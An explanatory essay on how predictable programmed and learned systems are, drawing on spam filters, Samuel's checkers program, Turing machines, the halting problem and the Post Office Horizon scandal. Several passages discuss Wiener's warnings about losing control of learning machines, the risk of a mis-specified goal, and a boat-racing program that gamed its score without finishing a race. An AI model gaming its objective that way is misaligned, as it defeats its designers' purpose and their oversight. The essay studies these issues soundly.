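# Predictability of programmed and learned systems, and what it means for trust in AI

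## What predictability and trust mean for a machine

A machine is predictable to the degree that people can tell in advance what it will do. Predictability has long been a reason to let machines handle money, records and lives, and people began to dispute it once engineers started building software that learns its behaviour from data. Programmed systems, such as most payroll software, follow rules that people wrote. The language models behind chatbots are learned systems, which run on numbers that a computer adjusted by training on examples or rewards.

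A recurring argument for trusting machines is that they are more predictable and less treacherous than people, because they do only what their makers built them to do. The idea goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Ordinary users act on a similar belief. In an experiment reported in *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019), 160 people booking airline tickets gave their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the difference vanished among people who did not already believe that machines were superior. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall expects that future AIs could be more honest than humans, who are good at believing their own lies, and that they would have reason to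 keep the ability to be "guaranteeably trustworthy". By contrast, an essay in Scientific American argues that people can mostly predict one another because they share the experience of being human, which they do not share with an AI.

The other claim is that learning destroys the assurance. RedShark News' *Can we ever really trust AI?* gives the popular version. It says that ordinary software is "strictly deterministic" and that a programmer can step through it line by line, whereas AI is "the definitive black box". It also concedes that passengers trust pilots without knowing how pilots work inside. Some developers share the worry. All the respondents interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) named unpredictability as a main concern. One said that their team had cut functions from its system to make it more predictable, and that unexplained results then became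 rarer.

### Two ways to build a spam filter

A spam filter is small enough to check by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) describes first spending about six months writing rules to detect features of spam. Checking only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam). But he could not catch the last few percent, and whenever he made the rules stricter, he lost more good mail.

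He then wrote a filter that learns from labelled mail. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones. The program cuts each message into tokens, which are mostly words but include scraps of formatting code, and counts how often each token occurs in each pile. From the counts it computes the probability that a message with that token in it is spam:

p = (b/B) ÷ (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b and g are the token's occurrences in spam and in good mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two piles. Suppose that a word occurs 40 times in 4,000 spams and twice in 4,000 good messages. Then b/B is 0.01, 2g/G is 0.001, and p comes to 0.91. (The program also keeps every p between 0.01 and 0.99 and ignores rare tokens.) When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule:

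P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

A message with P above 0.9 counts as spam.

Graham decided much of this himself, including what a token is, how many tokens to combine, where to put the threshold, and that a word that is new to the filter gets 0.4. He also chose the 2 in the formula, which reflects his judgement that, for most users, losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Without the 2, the word in the example would get 0.95. The table of probabilities, however, came from the mail, and parts of it surprised him. The token "ff0000", the web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The word "describe" did not occur in any of his 4,000 spams.

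In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, the weights correspond to Graham's table. The network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. People write the architecture, which fixes how many weights there are and how the arithmetic runs. They also write the score, which measures success, and the training procedure, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples to try to improve that score. Nobody writes the weights themselves, and a large language model has billions of them.

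Working products often mix the two methods. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, applies many tests written by people, and each test that matches a message adds or subtracts points. By default, a total of 5.0 marks the message as spam, according to the email vendor Egressif. Training sets the point values. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* describes a small neural network that chooses them to keep both missed spam and false positives low.

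Today's AI agents are mixtures too, since each is a learned model inside a written program. The program sends the model a text describing the task. The model returns text that the program reads as a command, such as to open a file or send an email. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. If the makers write a ban on large payments into the program, it works like any other line of code, but if they put it in the instructions to the model, whether it holds depends on the model's weights.

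### Four kinds of predictability

Calling a machine predictable can mean that it has any of four properties, and these are not split between the two kinds of filter in the way the black-box argument suggests.

Repeatability means that the same input in the same state gives the same output. RedShark News treats this as the virtue of traditional software, but Graham's trained filter has it too. While its table stays fixed, the filter gives the same answer whenever it receives the same message. Further training changes the filter's state, and Graham wanted users to keep training it through a separate delete-as-spam button, so a message that passes in March might fail in June. A maker who wants repeatability can stop the training and keep the table fixed.

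Foreseeability means that someone can say what the system will do before anyone runs it. SpamAssassin once had a rule called FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, which added points to mail with a date "grossly in the future", defined as any year from 2010 to 2099. Uhlar (2008), in *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, complained to the developers that this rule and a similar one together added too many points. In November 2008, Lee Maguire looked at the rule and replied that in 14 months it would begin to match legitimate mail.

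At the start of 2010, the spam filter Apache SpamAssassin began penalising all mail for its date. *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010) reports that every message gained 3.4 points. In *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, O'Shea (2010) put the addition at up to 3.6 and apologised on behalf of the project. That is below the spam threshold of 5.0, but it left little room for points from other rules. After ritz reported the problem in *SpamAssassin new year 2010 issue with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, the software company Red Hat acknowledged that many emails had wrongly counted as spam. A developer had corrected the rule in June 2009, but nobody had sent the correction to users of the current version.

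Maguire needed to read only one line. Nobody could do the same with Graham's code, because the code does not contain the table. With the table, a patient person could work out the verdict on a given message, but only by running the filter on paper. Graham mentions a spam that got through because it happened to be full of words from his own correspondence, including "perl", "python" and the name of his friend Morris. He had not foreseen the miss, but he could explain it afterwards number by number. So his filter is not opaque, if opacity means that people cannot follow a system's workings well enough to explain its outputs. Learning made the filter harder to predict, but Graham could still explain what it did. With a network of billions of weights, people usually can neither predict the outputs nor explain them, which may be why those who make the black-box argument conflate prediction with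 explanation.

Rate predictability means that people can estimate in advance how often a behaviour will occur over many cases, even if they cannot predict any single one. Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and, on his count, threw out no good mail. Such a figure is a sound reason to use a filter, but it applies to one design working on one stream of mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) compares his results with those of an earlier filter by Pantel and Lin that used the same statistical principle. Theirs caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, while Graham's caught 99.5% with under 0.03%. A rate also holds only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and Graham admits that spam evolves. The date rule is a more severe example of this problem. Anyone who had counted its errors on legitimate mail in December 2009 would have found almost none, but that count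 would have been worthless a day into January.

An average can also hide where a system fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on the fog, and two more show no simple pattern. A passenger who knew the route could judge when to take the car that has trouble with bends, but not when to take the cars without a pattern. The paper argues that for general-purpose AI, checking every possible case is infeasible and an average is too coarse, so it is more useful to predict where a system will succeed and where it will fail.

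Fidelity to purpose means that the system does what its makers wanted, not merely what the code or the score specified. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets its intended purpose. FH_DATE_PAST_20XX would have passed verification on the day it began to count against legitimate mail. Its behaviour was repeatable, and one reader had predicted it to the month, but it was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. Graham could not have listed his trained filter's verdicts beforehand, yet it served his purpose better than the rules he had written by hand.

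People who say that a machine does only what people built it to do are therefore promising both that it will follow its rule and that the rule is right. Writing the rule by hand ensures that the machine follows it, but helps make the rule right only if somebody reads it, sees the mistake and gets the fix to the people who need it. In SpamAssassin's case, the last step failed.

### Reliance, trust and treachery

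Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, without assuming anything about its motives. Trust is reliance that also credits the other party with goodwill or commitment, so that a failure can count as betrayal, though philosophers dispute the details. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of work by the philosopher Ryan, repeats the example of an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Employees who know this can rely on him but have no reason to trust him. Treachery is acting against someone who trusts you while concealing that you do so. The spam-filter rule FH_DATE_PAST_20XX made people lose mail but betrayed nobody, since it had no motives and anyone could read its text. In that sense, the claim that machines are less treacherous than people is trivially true of a spam filter.

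It also leaves out the people behind the machine. Sundar warned, in Penn State's report of his experiment, that those who develop and run computers could exploit the belief that computers do not want anyone's data. Users also seem to hold people and machines to different standards. In research that the World Economic Forum (2021) published, participants judged a person who plagiarised song lyrics more harshly than a robot that did the same. It is uncertain how far such findings apply to newer systems. CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* points out that most research on trust in automation concerns machines that follow a script, and fewer studies deal with machines that learn.

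### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and leaves other software to other laws. The first point of *Article 3* distinguishes an AI system by whether it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that rest on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This is very nearly the distinction between learned and programmed systems. The Act also separates what training supplies from what people set. It defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", and it mentions non-learnable parameters too.

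The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the definition in more detail, though they do not bind the courts. They apply the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building of the system, so the test is how the system came to work as it does. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled. Learning after release is optional, so a system with frozen weights still counts. The European Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives, which may come from its training data, from the purpose its provider intends, and quotes the recital's warning that the two may differ, which is the gap in fidelity in legal terms. The definition excludes database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and a chess program that searches through moves and judges positions with a hand-written formula.

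In borderline cases, the legal definition of AI does not match the technical distinction between programmed and learned systems. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although people encoded their knowledge by hand. They exclude some systems that learn, because a basic statistical rule could match their performance, and certain uses of established methods such as logistic regression. SpamAssassin would be hard to classify. People write its tests, and the network that sets the points is, by Apache SpamAssassin's description, a single unit with a logistic output, which is close to logistic regression. When the guidelines first came out, in February 2025, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the choice of examples and argued that the guidelines had magnified a contradiction in the recital over rules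 that people define. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), objected to the exclusion of machine-learning systems on the basis of their performance. The final text of July 2025 still contains that exclusion.

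## Samuel's checkers program and whether a machine can exceed its instructions

Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine does whatever people know how to order it to perform. Turing restated the remark as the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, because he was hasty in calculating what they would do and made mistakes. He thought that people who disagreed were assuming that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind.

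Near the end of the paper, Turing also replied that people could build a simple machine and teach it with rewards and punishments instead of programming an adult mind directly. The teacher would know little about what went on inside the machine but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Graham, by contrast, could explain his spam filter's verdicts but could not foresee them.

Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered a claim Lovelace hadn't made. Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and she never mentioned surprise. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend can come up with an original theorem that surprises nobody. Delacroix calls Turing's surprises trivial because they reflect only how little data people can store and process. A surprise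 is non-trivial if it makes people revise their understanding. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, caused one in 2016 with a move whose value no expert had anticipated. She argues that the experts, rather than AlphaGo, originated something when they saw that the move contradicted their assumptions. In her view, originating something means challenging what other people expect while staying intelligible to them, and she found no machine that could do it.

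Delacroix is right about what Lovelace wrote. Turing later treated the two ideas as nearly the same. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he said he was inclined to credit a machine with originating something if it did something interesting that nobody had anticipated. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine has to worry about trivial surprises too. SpamAssassin's date rule, for example, caused people to lose mail without originating anything.

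### How the checkers program learned

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned to play better than he did after 8 or 10 hours of machine time on an IBM 704. Samuel gave it the rules of checkers, a goal and a list of features that might matter in a position. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or whether it was good or bad. He left out standard openings and other expert knowledge because he wanted to study learning.

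The program chooses a move by looking ahead. It works out every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves. If a capture is pending it looks further, up to a limit of 20. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, since that would take longer than the universe has existed. So it stops and gives each position it has reached a score, which is a weighted sum:

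score = piece advantage + (w₁ × f₁) + (w₂ × f₂) + … + (w₁₆ × f₁₆)

Each f measures how the two sides compare on one feature, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is that feature's weight.

The program then works backwards from these scores on the assumption that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine. Suppose it has two possible moves. The replies to the first lead to positions worth +50 and −7, and the replies to the second lead to positions worth +4 and +3. The opponent would choose the reply worth −7 after the first move and the reply worth +3 after the second. So the program plays the second move, and +3 becomes the looked-ahead score of the current position.

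The program learns by correcting the weights, but Samuel's only measure of a good position was the weighted sum he wanted to improve. A crude sum is more reliable when the program applies it several moves ahead, because by then a threatened capture has happened and shows up in the piece count. Samuel therefore used the looked-ahead score to correct the immediate one. On each turn, the program scores the board directly and stores the result. On its next turn, it computes the looked-ahead score of the new position and subtracts the stored score. Samuel called the difference delta.

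A small example with invented numbers shows one correction. Suppose that the pieces are level and only two features count, mobility with a weight of 16 and centre control with a weight of 4. The machine is slightly behind on mobility (−1) and well ahead in the centre (+5). The immediate score is

(16 × −1) + (4 × 5) = +4

On the next turn the looked-ahead score is −8, so delta is −8 − 4 = −12, which means the earlier sum was too high. Mobility had moved the sum in the right direction, because its contribution was negative like delta, and centre control had moved it in the wrong direction.

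The program does not change the weights directly. For each feature it keeps a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that records how well the sign of the feature's contribution has matched the sign of delta so far. It updates each correlation C by the rule

new C = C + (m − C) ÷ N

where m is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and N is 16 early in play and larger later, so that each new case counts for less. If mobility stood at 0.40 and centre control at 0.20, they become

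0.40 + (1 − 0.40) ÷ 16 = 0.4375

0.20 + (−1 − 0.20) ÷ 16 = 0.125

The feature with the highest correlation gets the maximum weight, here 16. For any other feature, the program divides the highest correlation by that feature's correlation, rounds down to a whole number n, and halves the maximum weight n times. Before the update, the ratio for centre control was 2, so its weight was 4. Now the ratio is 3.5, so n is 3 and the weight falls to 2. With the new weights, the old position scores −16 + 10 = −6, which is much closer to −8.

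The program practiced mostly by playing both sides. One player, Alpha, corrected its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor set of weights. The program also used only 16 features at a time from a list of 38, replacing those that proved least useful.

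The first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted in a position's favour now counted against it. Samuel found several causes, including blunders by the opponent, which misled the program by making positions turn out better than they should have. He made the corrections smaller when delta was positive, along with other changes. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first 28. He warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during some of the tests.

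The resulting program had weak openings and never learned to play conventionally, but it was good in the middle game. After the first 28 games, it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending that beginners learn. Samuel had not programmed these strengths and weaknesses, and he could not have found them by reading the code.

Samuel still had to supply the program's goal. He fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand, because with the sign reversed the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers and keep improving at it. He also identified a flaw in his method. Since the program adjusts its scoring until the current score agrees with the later one, it could succeed perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by requiring the score to include piece advantage. Some later designers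 did not notice such flaws in time, and one trained boat-racing program scored well without ever finishing a race.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), soon used the checkers program to argue that people could lose full control of machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, he attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought the belief dangerous because people took it to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. The checkers machines could beat the man who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that their tactics could be quite unforeseen and that they showed originality even in how they weighted their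 strategy. He concluded that their maker no longer had completely effective control over them.

Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. But if the machine works faster than they can follow, they may understand what it did only after the damage is done, like a driver who reacts when the car has already hit the wall. He was also concerned about the goal a machine is given. He imagined an automatic bottle factory, set to maximise production, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. When people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they must be sure that its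 purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel published a refutation in Science the same year. He defended the same position four years later in an interview for Gilbert Burck's Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). Samuel scoffed at the idea that a machine would ever have a will of its own. He said programs might one day modify their own rules or design better machines, but only after people had shown them how to proceed. Burck added that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its program and its data. Samuel said the machine had won at checkers without knowing anything he could not know. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

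Burck's statement is right about repeatability. Given the same weights and the same board, the checkers program computes the same result, and someone with the record of past games can recompute the weights too. Samuel's denial that a machine has a will also answers the fear of treachery. But Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without needing a will, by doing exactly what he set it to do.

Wiener was right about foreseeability, and Samuel's own explanation supports him. If a person would need years to repeat the analysis behind a move, knowing that the move follows from the program does not help anyone predict it. Turing had already made the same point, that people who know a fact do not immediately see all its consequences.

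Wiener's claim about speed, that a machine is dangerous when it acts on the world faster than anyone checks it, fits the checkers program less well. The program only played checkers in a laboratory, and it took about 30 seconds per move. It printed its leading features and their correlations at intervals, and Samuel could restore an earlier state by hand. He saw the learning go wrong and repaired it.

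Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the field was neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", arguing that computers had done a great deal of good. This was a fair description of the computers of the time, but few of them learned anything, so their record barely tested a warning about learning machines.

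Samuel's confidence depended on the premise that people could not build a mechanical brain without understanding thinking, which has not held up. He told Burck that they would therefore control such a machine to the extent that they understood thinking. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its makers, and guessed that it was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Yet in 1959 he had described two routes to machine learning. One was to start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment. The other, which he chose because it was much more efficient, was to design a program that could learn only certain specific things. Today's language models come from the network route, and their makers did not first have to work out how to do what the models do.

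### A program of ten rules

Even a program that does not learn can behave in ways nobody can foresee. Turing showed this with the idealised computer he described in 1936, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a short table of rules. Which rule applies at each step depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The following table is a complete program with five states, which starts in state A on a tape full of zeros.

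| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

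A person wrote every rule of this Turing machine, it involves no chance or training, and its full rule table fits on a postcard. The machine stops after 47,176,870 steps, but it is still hard to tell from the table whether it ever stops.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989 while working on the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most steps a machine with a given number of states can run before it stops. The maximum is 6 steps for two states, 21 for three and 107 for four. There are 21¹⁰ possible tables for five states, or nearly 17 trillion, and for 35 years nobody knew whether another of them ran longer before stopping. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the five-state maximum is 47,176,870 steps, and a proof-checking program confirmed the proof.

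People can explain the long run after the event. The machine builds up blocks of ones, and the lengths of the blocks follow a simple recipe that starts with n = 0. If n divides by 3, the next number is (5n + 18) ÷ 3. If n leaves a remainder of 1, the next number is (5n + 22) ÷ 3. If it leaves a remainder of 2, the recipe stops. This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. Anyone can use the recipe to reproduce a run of 47 million steps in a few minutes. But a reader has to do the sums to find out that a remainder of 2 first turns up on the fifteenth number, rather than on the third or never. So in practice people can't foresee what this written program will do by reading its text, even though it runs the same way every time and its workings can be understood.

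### What the theorems rule out

Turing proved in 1936 that no general tool can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. This result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If such a tool, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no.

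When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no tool can do what H was supposed to do.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a checker C could decide whether any program marks one particular email as spam. Let G be a filter that marks the email as spam. For any program P and input x, we can build a new program Q that first runs P on x and discards the result. If P finishes, Q then runs G on the email.

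If P stops on x, Q then behaves exactly like G and marks the email. If P never stops, Q never reaches G and marks nothing. C's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, which would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so C cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties, except that if a program that never stops has the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead.

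Both theorems are about a single method that must work for all programs. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, or about a large family of them. The Busy Beaver Challenge settled the halting question for every five-state machine on a blank tape. The six-state problem is open, and for at least one six-state machine, whether it halts depends on an unsolved question about a recipe much like the one above.

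Many useful programs also avoid the halting problem by design. Graham's spam filter always finishes because it does a fixed calculation on a message of limited length. A neural network that turns one input into one output also always finishes. An AI agent, which keeps sending results back to its model, could run forever, but its makers can limit the number of steps. In theory, someone could check such systems completely by trying every input up to a given size, but in practice there are far too many inputs. The theorems apply to written and learned programs alike, so they cannot show that learning is what makes a system unpredictable.

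The strongest practical counterexample is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which resources each program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as its specification allows. Programs might make more sequences of requests to the kernel than anyone could test, but the proof covers all of them by showing that each operation, started from any permitted state, does only what the specification permits. People can therefore know that the kernel will stay within its specification without predicting any particular run.

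The proof took about 20 person-years of work. The original version assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions) and some hand-written low-level code were correct. It also could not show that the specification met users' needs, which was the problem with SpamAssassin's date rule.

In principle, it is possible to prove things about learned systems too, since a trained network is also a definite calculation. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks. The method is hard to extend to a large language model because of the model's size and because a proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do. People often train a system because they cannot write that statement. Graham, for example, could not define spam well enough to prove anything useful against the definition.

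### Yampolskiy's argument

These theorems limit general methods, but people can still verify a particular program, as they have with seL4. Some writers nonetheless conclude from the theorems that AI is unpredictable by nature. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals, and cites Rice's theorem as a related result. It also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that there are fundamental limits to verifying that a particular piece of code will always behave well unless someone runs it. That misreads the theorems by applying a limit on general methods to a particular program. Running a program does not prove how it will always behave, either, because a run covers only the inputs that someone tried.

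Yampolskiy's own proof does not use the theorems. He supposes that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. He concludes that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.

This argument has some merit. If Samuel could have foreseen every move of his program while sitting at the board, he could have played those moves himself, and it would not have beaten him. The argument therefore requires only a system that is better than the predictor at the task, not a superintelligence. It also applies to people, since a club player cannot foresee every move of a grandmaster. To that extent, it gives no reason to think machines are less predictable than people.

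The proof shows only that a person cannot predict all the decisions. They may still be able to predict many of them. For example, anyone can predict a checkers program's move when only one move is legal. The proof also depends on the person working unaided. Someone with a copy of the system could run the copy first to see what it does. This is not strictly foresight, because it requires running the system, but it may be enough for safety if the copy runs where it can do no harm and the real system then receives the same inputs.

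Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible, which leaves room for rate predictability. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. They found that people can predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems even though they cannot work out the fine detail without simulating every step. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people might predict a future shaped by superintelligence if they knew what values its makers would give it.

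But Yampolskiy's proof does not support his further conclusion that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible for ever. To know that a system is safe, people only need to know that it will not do certain things, and they can know this without predicting what it will do. For example, a payment limit hard-coded outside an agent's model gives assurance that the agent will not exceed that limit. Complete safety may still be impossible for other reasons, such as the difficulty of listing every harmful outcome or the chance that hardware fails, but those reasons apply to written programs too.

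Yampolskiy's best example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers did not know which move it would make on each turn. He writes that they could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". People can often foresee a result without foreseeing the steps, as a taxi passenger may know the destination but not the route.

Such a forecast is only as good as the evidence behind it. Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Its developers knew its goal both times, but to judge whether it was strong enough, they needed to know how often it beat good opponents. The forecast also depends on the makers having given the machine the right goal, which is easy in chess because the rules define winning. If Samuel had reversed the sign of his piece-advantage term, he could have predicted, without knowing a single move,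 that the program would get better at giving its pieces away.

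## The Post Office Horizon system, a written program believed over people

Horizon is the till and accounting system that British post offices have used since about 1999. It follows rules that people wrote, it does not learn, and its calculations are mostly addition. For more than a decade, the Post Office used its figures to prosecute people who ran its branches, many of whom had taken no money.

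Postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run a branch under contract, often inside their own shop. When a branch held less cash and stock than Horizon recorded, the Post Office treated the shortfall as a real loss and held the postmaster liable for it. In England and Wales, the Post Office could also investigate and prosecute the postmaster itself, even though it was the party claiming the loss. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the former High Court judge Sir Wyn Williams, the Post Office prosecuted people on Horizon data from 2000 until the autumn of 2013. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also prosecuted people on Horizon data, and continued for some years longer. The inquiry considers it likely that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. It also received evidence of 50 to 60 people who were prosecuted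 but not convicted.

Some postmasters went to prison, and others lost their businesses or went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to false shortfalls. The inquiry could not make a definite finding about those deaths, but it did not rule out a link.

Postmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. About 555 of them, led by Alan Bates, eventually sued, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court on whether the system was reliable. Fraser (2019) examined 29 alleged bugs (mistakes in the software) one at a time in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*.

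### How Horizon produced false balances

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice so that the two entries cancel out. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by £8.40, so a change in the total means there is a mistake. Horizon Online, which replaced the original "Legacy" Horizon in 2010, checked that each customer's basket summed to zero before storing it. This check covered sales, but a balance could still go wrong later, when the postmaster closed the books for the trading period and "rolled over" to the next one.

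The receipts and payments mismatch bug did this in 2010. Suppose a branch has £100 less cash than Horizon shows (the figure is invented).

1. The postmaster prints a trial balance, which shows the £100 shortfall, and presses the button to roll over.
2. Horizon offers a choice between moving the £100 into the local suspense account, a holding place for unresolved differences, and cancelling.
3. The postmaster cancels. The program returns to the previous screen, but it also wrongly clears the £100 from the figures at the counter.
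4. The postmaster rolls over in the same session. The counter now shows a branch in balance, while the central accounts still contain the £100 shortfall.

Horizon gave no explicit warning of the mismatch on the final balance, so a postmaster who did not read the report closely could miss it. The bug affected about 60 branches, mostly between August and October. The Post Office argued that only an unusual sequence of events would trigger the bug. Fraser disagreed, because a postmaster who sees a discrepancy may well press cancel. Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, fixed the bug by changing one file, which defined the steps of the rollover.

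The suspense account bug came from a change made to fix an earlier problem. At the end of 2010, some branches deleted a stock unit, which is a separately counted set of cash and stock, while it still had entries in local suspense. In July 2011, engineers changed how the system archived data from deleted stock units, and this left the old entries in the table from which Horizon built each branch's trading statement. Trading periods repeat every year, so when the same period came round again, Horizon counted the old entries a second time. If a branch had settled a £50 shortfall at the end of 2010, Horizon could show it owing another £50 a year later, although nothing was missing. By 2013, Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu had identified 14 affected branches.

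Both times, the computer did exactly what its code specified, but the code lacked fidelity to purpose, because nobody wanted an accounting system that dropped a shortfall from one set of books or charged for it twice. Someone could in principle have foreseen either fault by reading the code, as Lee Maguire did with SpamAssassin's date rule. But to foresee the second, they would have had to connect the archiving change with the yearly cycle of periods and with a stock unit that a branch had deleted months earlier. Horizon's documentation alone ran to more than 100,000 documents. Engineers have proved that a small program such as seL4 meets its specification, but Horizon was far larger.

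An older fault, the Callendar Square bug, shows that even repeatability can be of little use to the person at the counter. Legacy Horizon stored copies of a branch's records on its counters and relied on a program called Riposte to keep them the same. Sometimes Riposte failed to release a lock, and the copies stopped matching. A transfer of cash between two stock units could then go through twice. A postmaster who repeated the same steps on another day might get the right answer, because the state of the system had changed in a way nobody at the counter could see.

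### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

Fujitsu's staff traced the cause of each of these bugs and wrote it down, and the court later used their fault reports and lists of known errors. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee, Anne Chambers, wrote in an email that the Riposte problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told the postmasters. People could therefore understand Horizon, but the postmasters who had to answer for its figures did not have the records they needed to do so.

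Bugs caused some of the false shortfalls, but they do not explain why the Post Office took people to court over them. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before the system reached branches that it could show false losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known that it could make such errors. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the postmasters' claim. After the inquiry published its first volume, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades".

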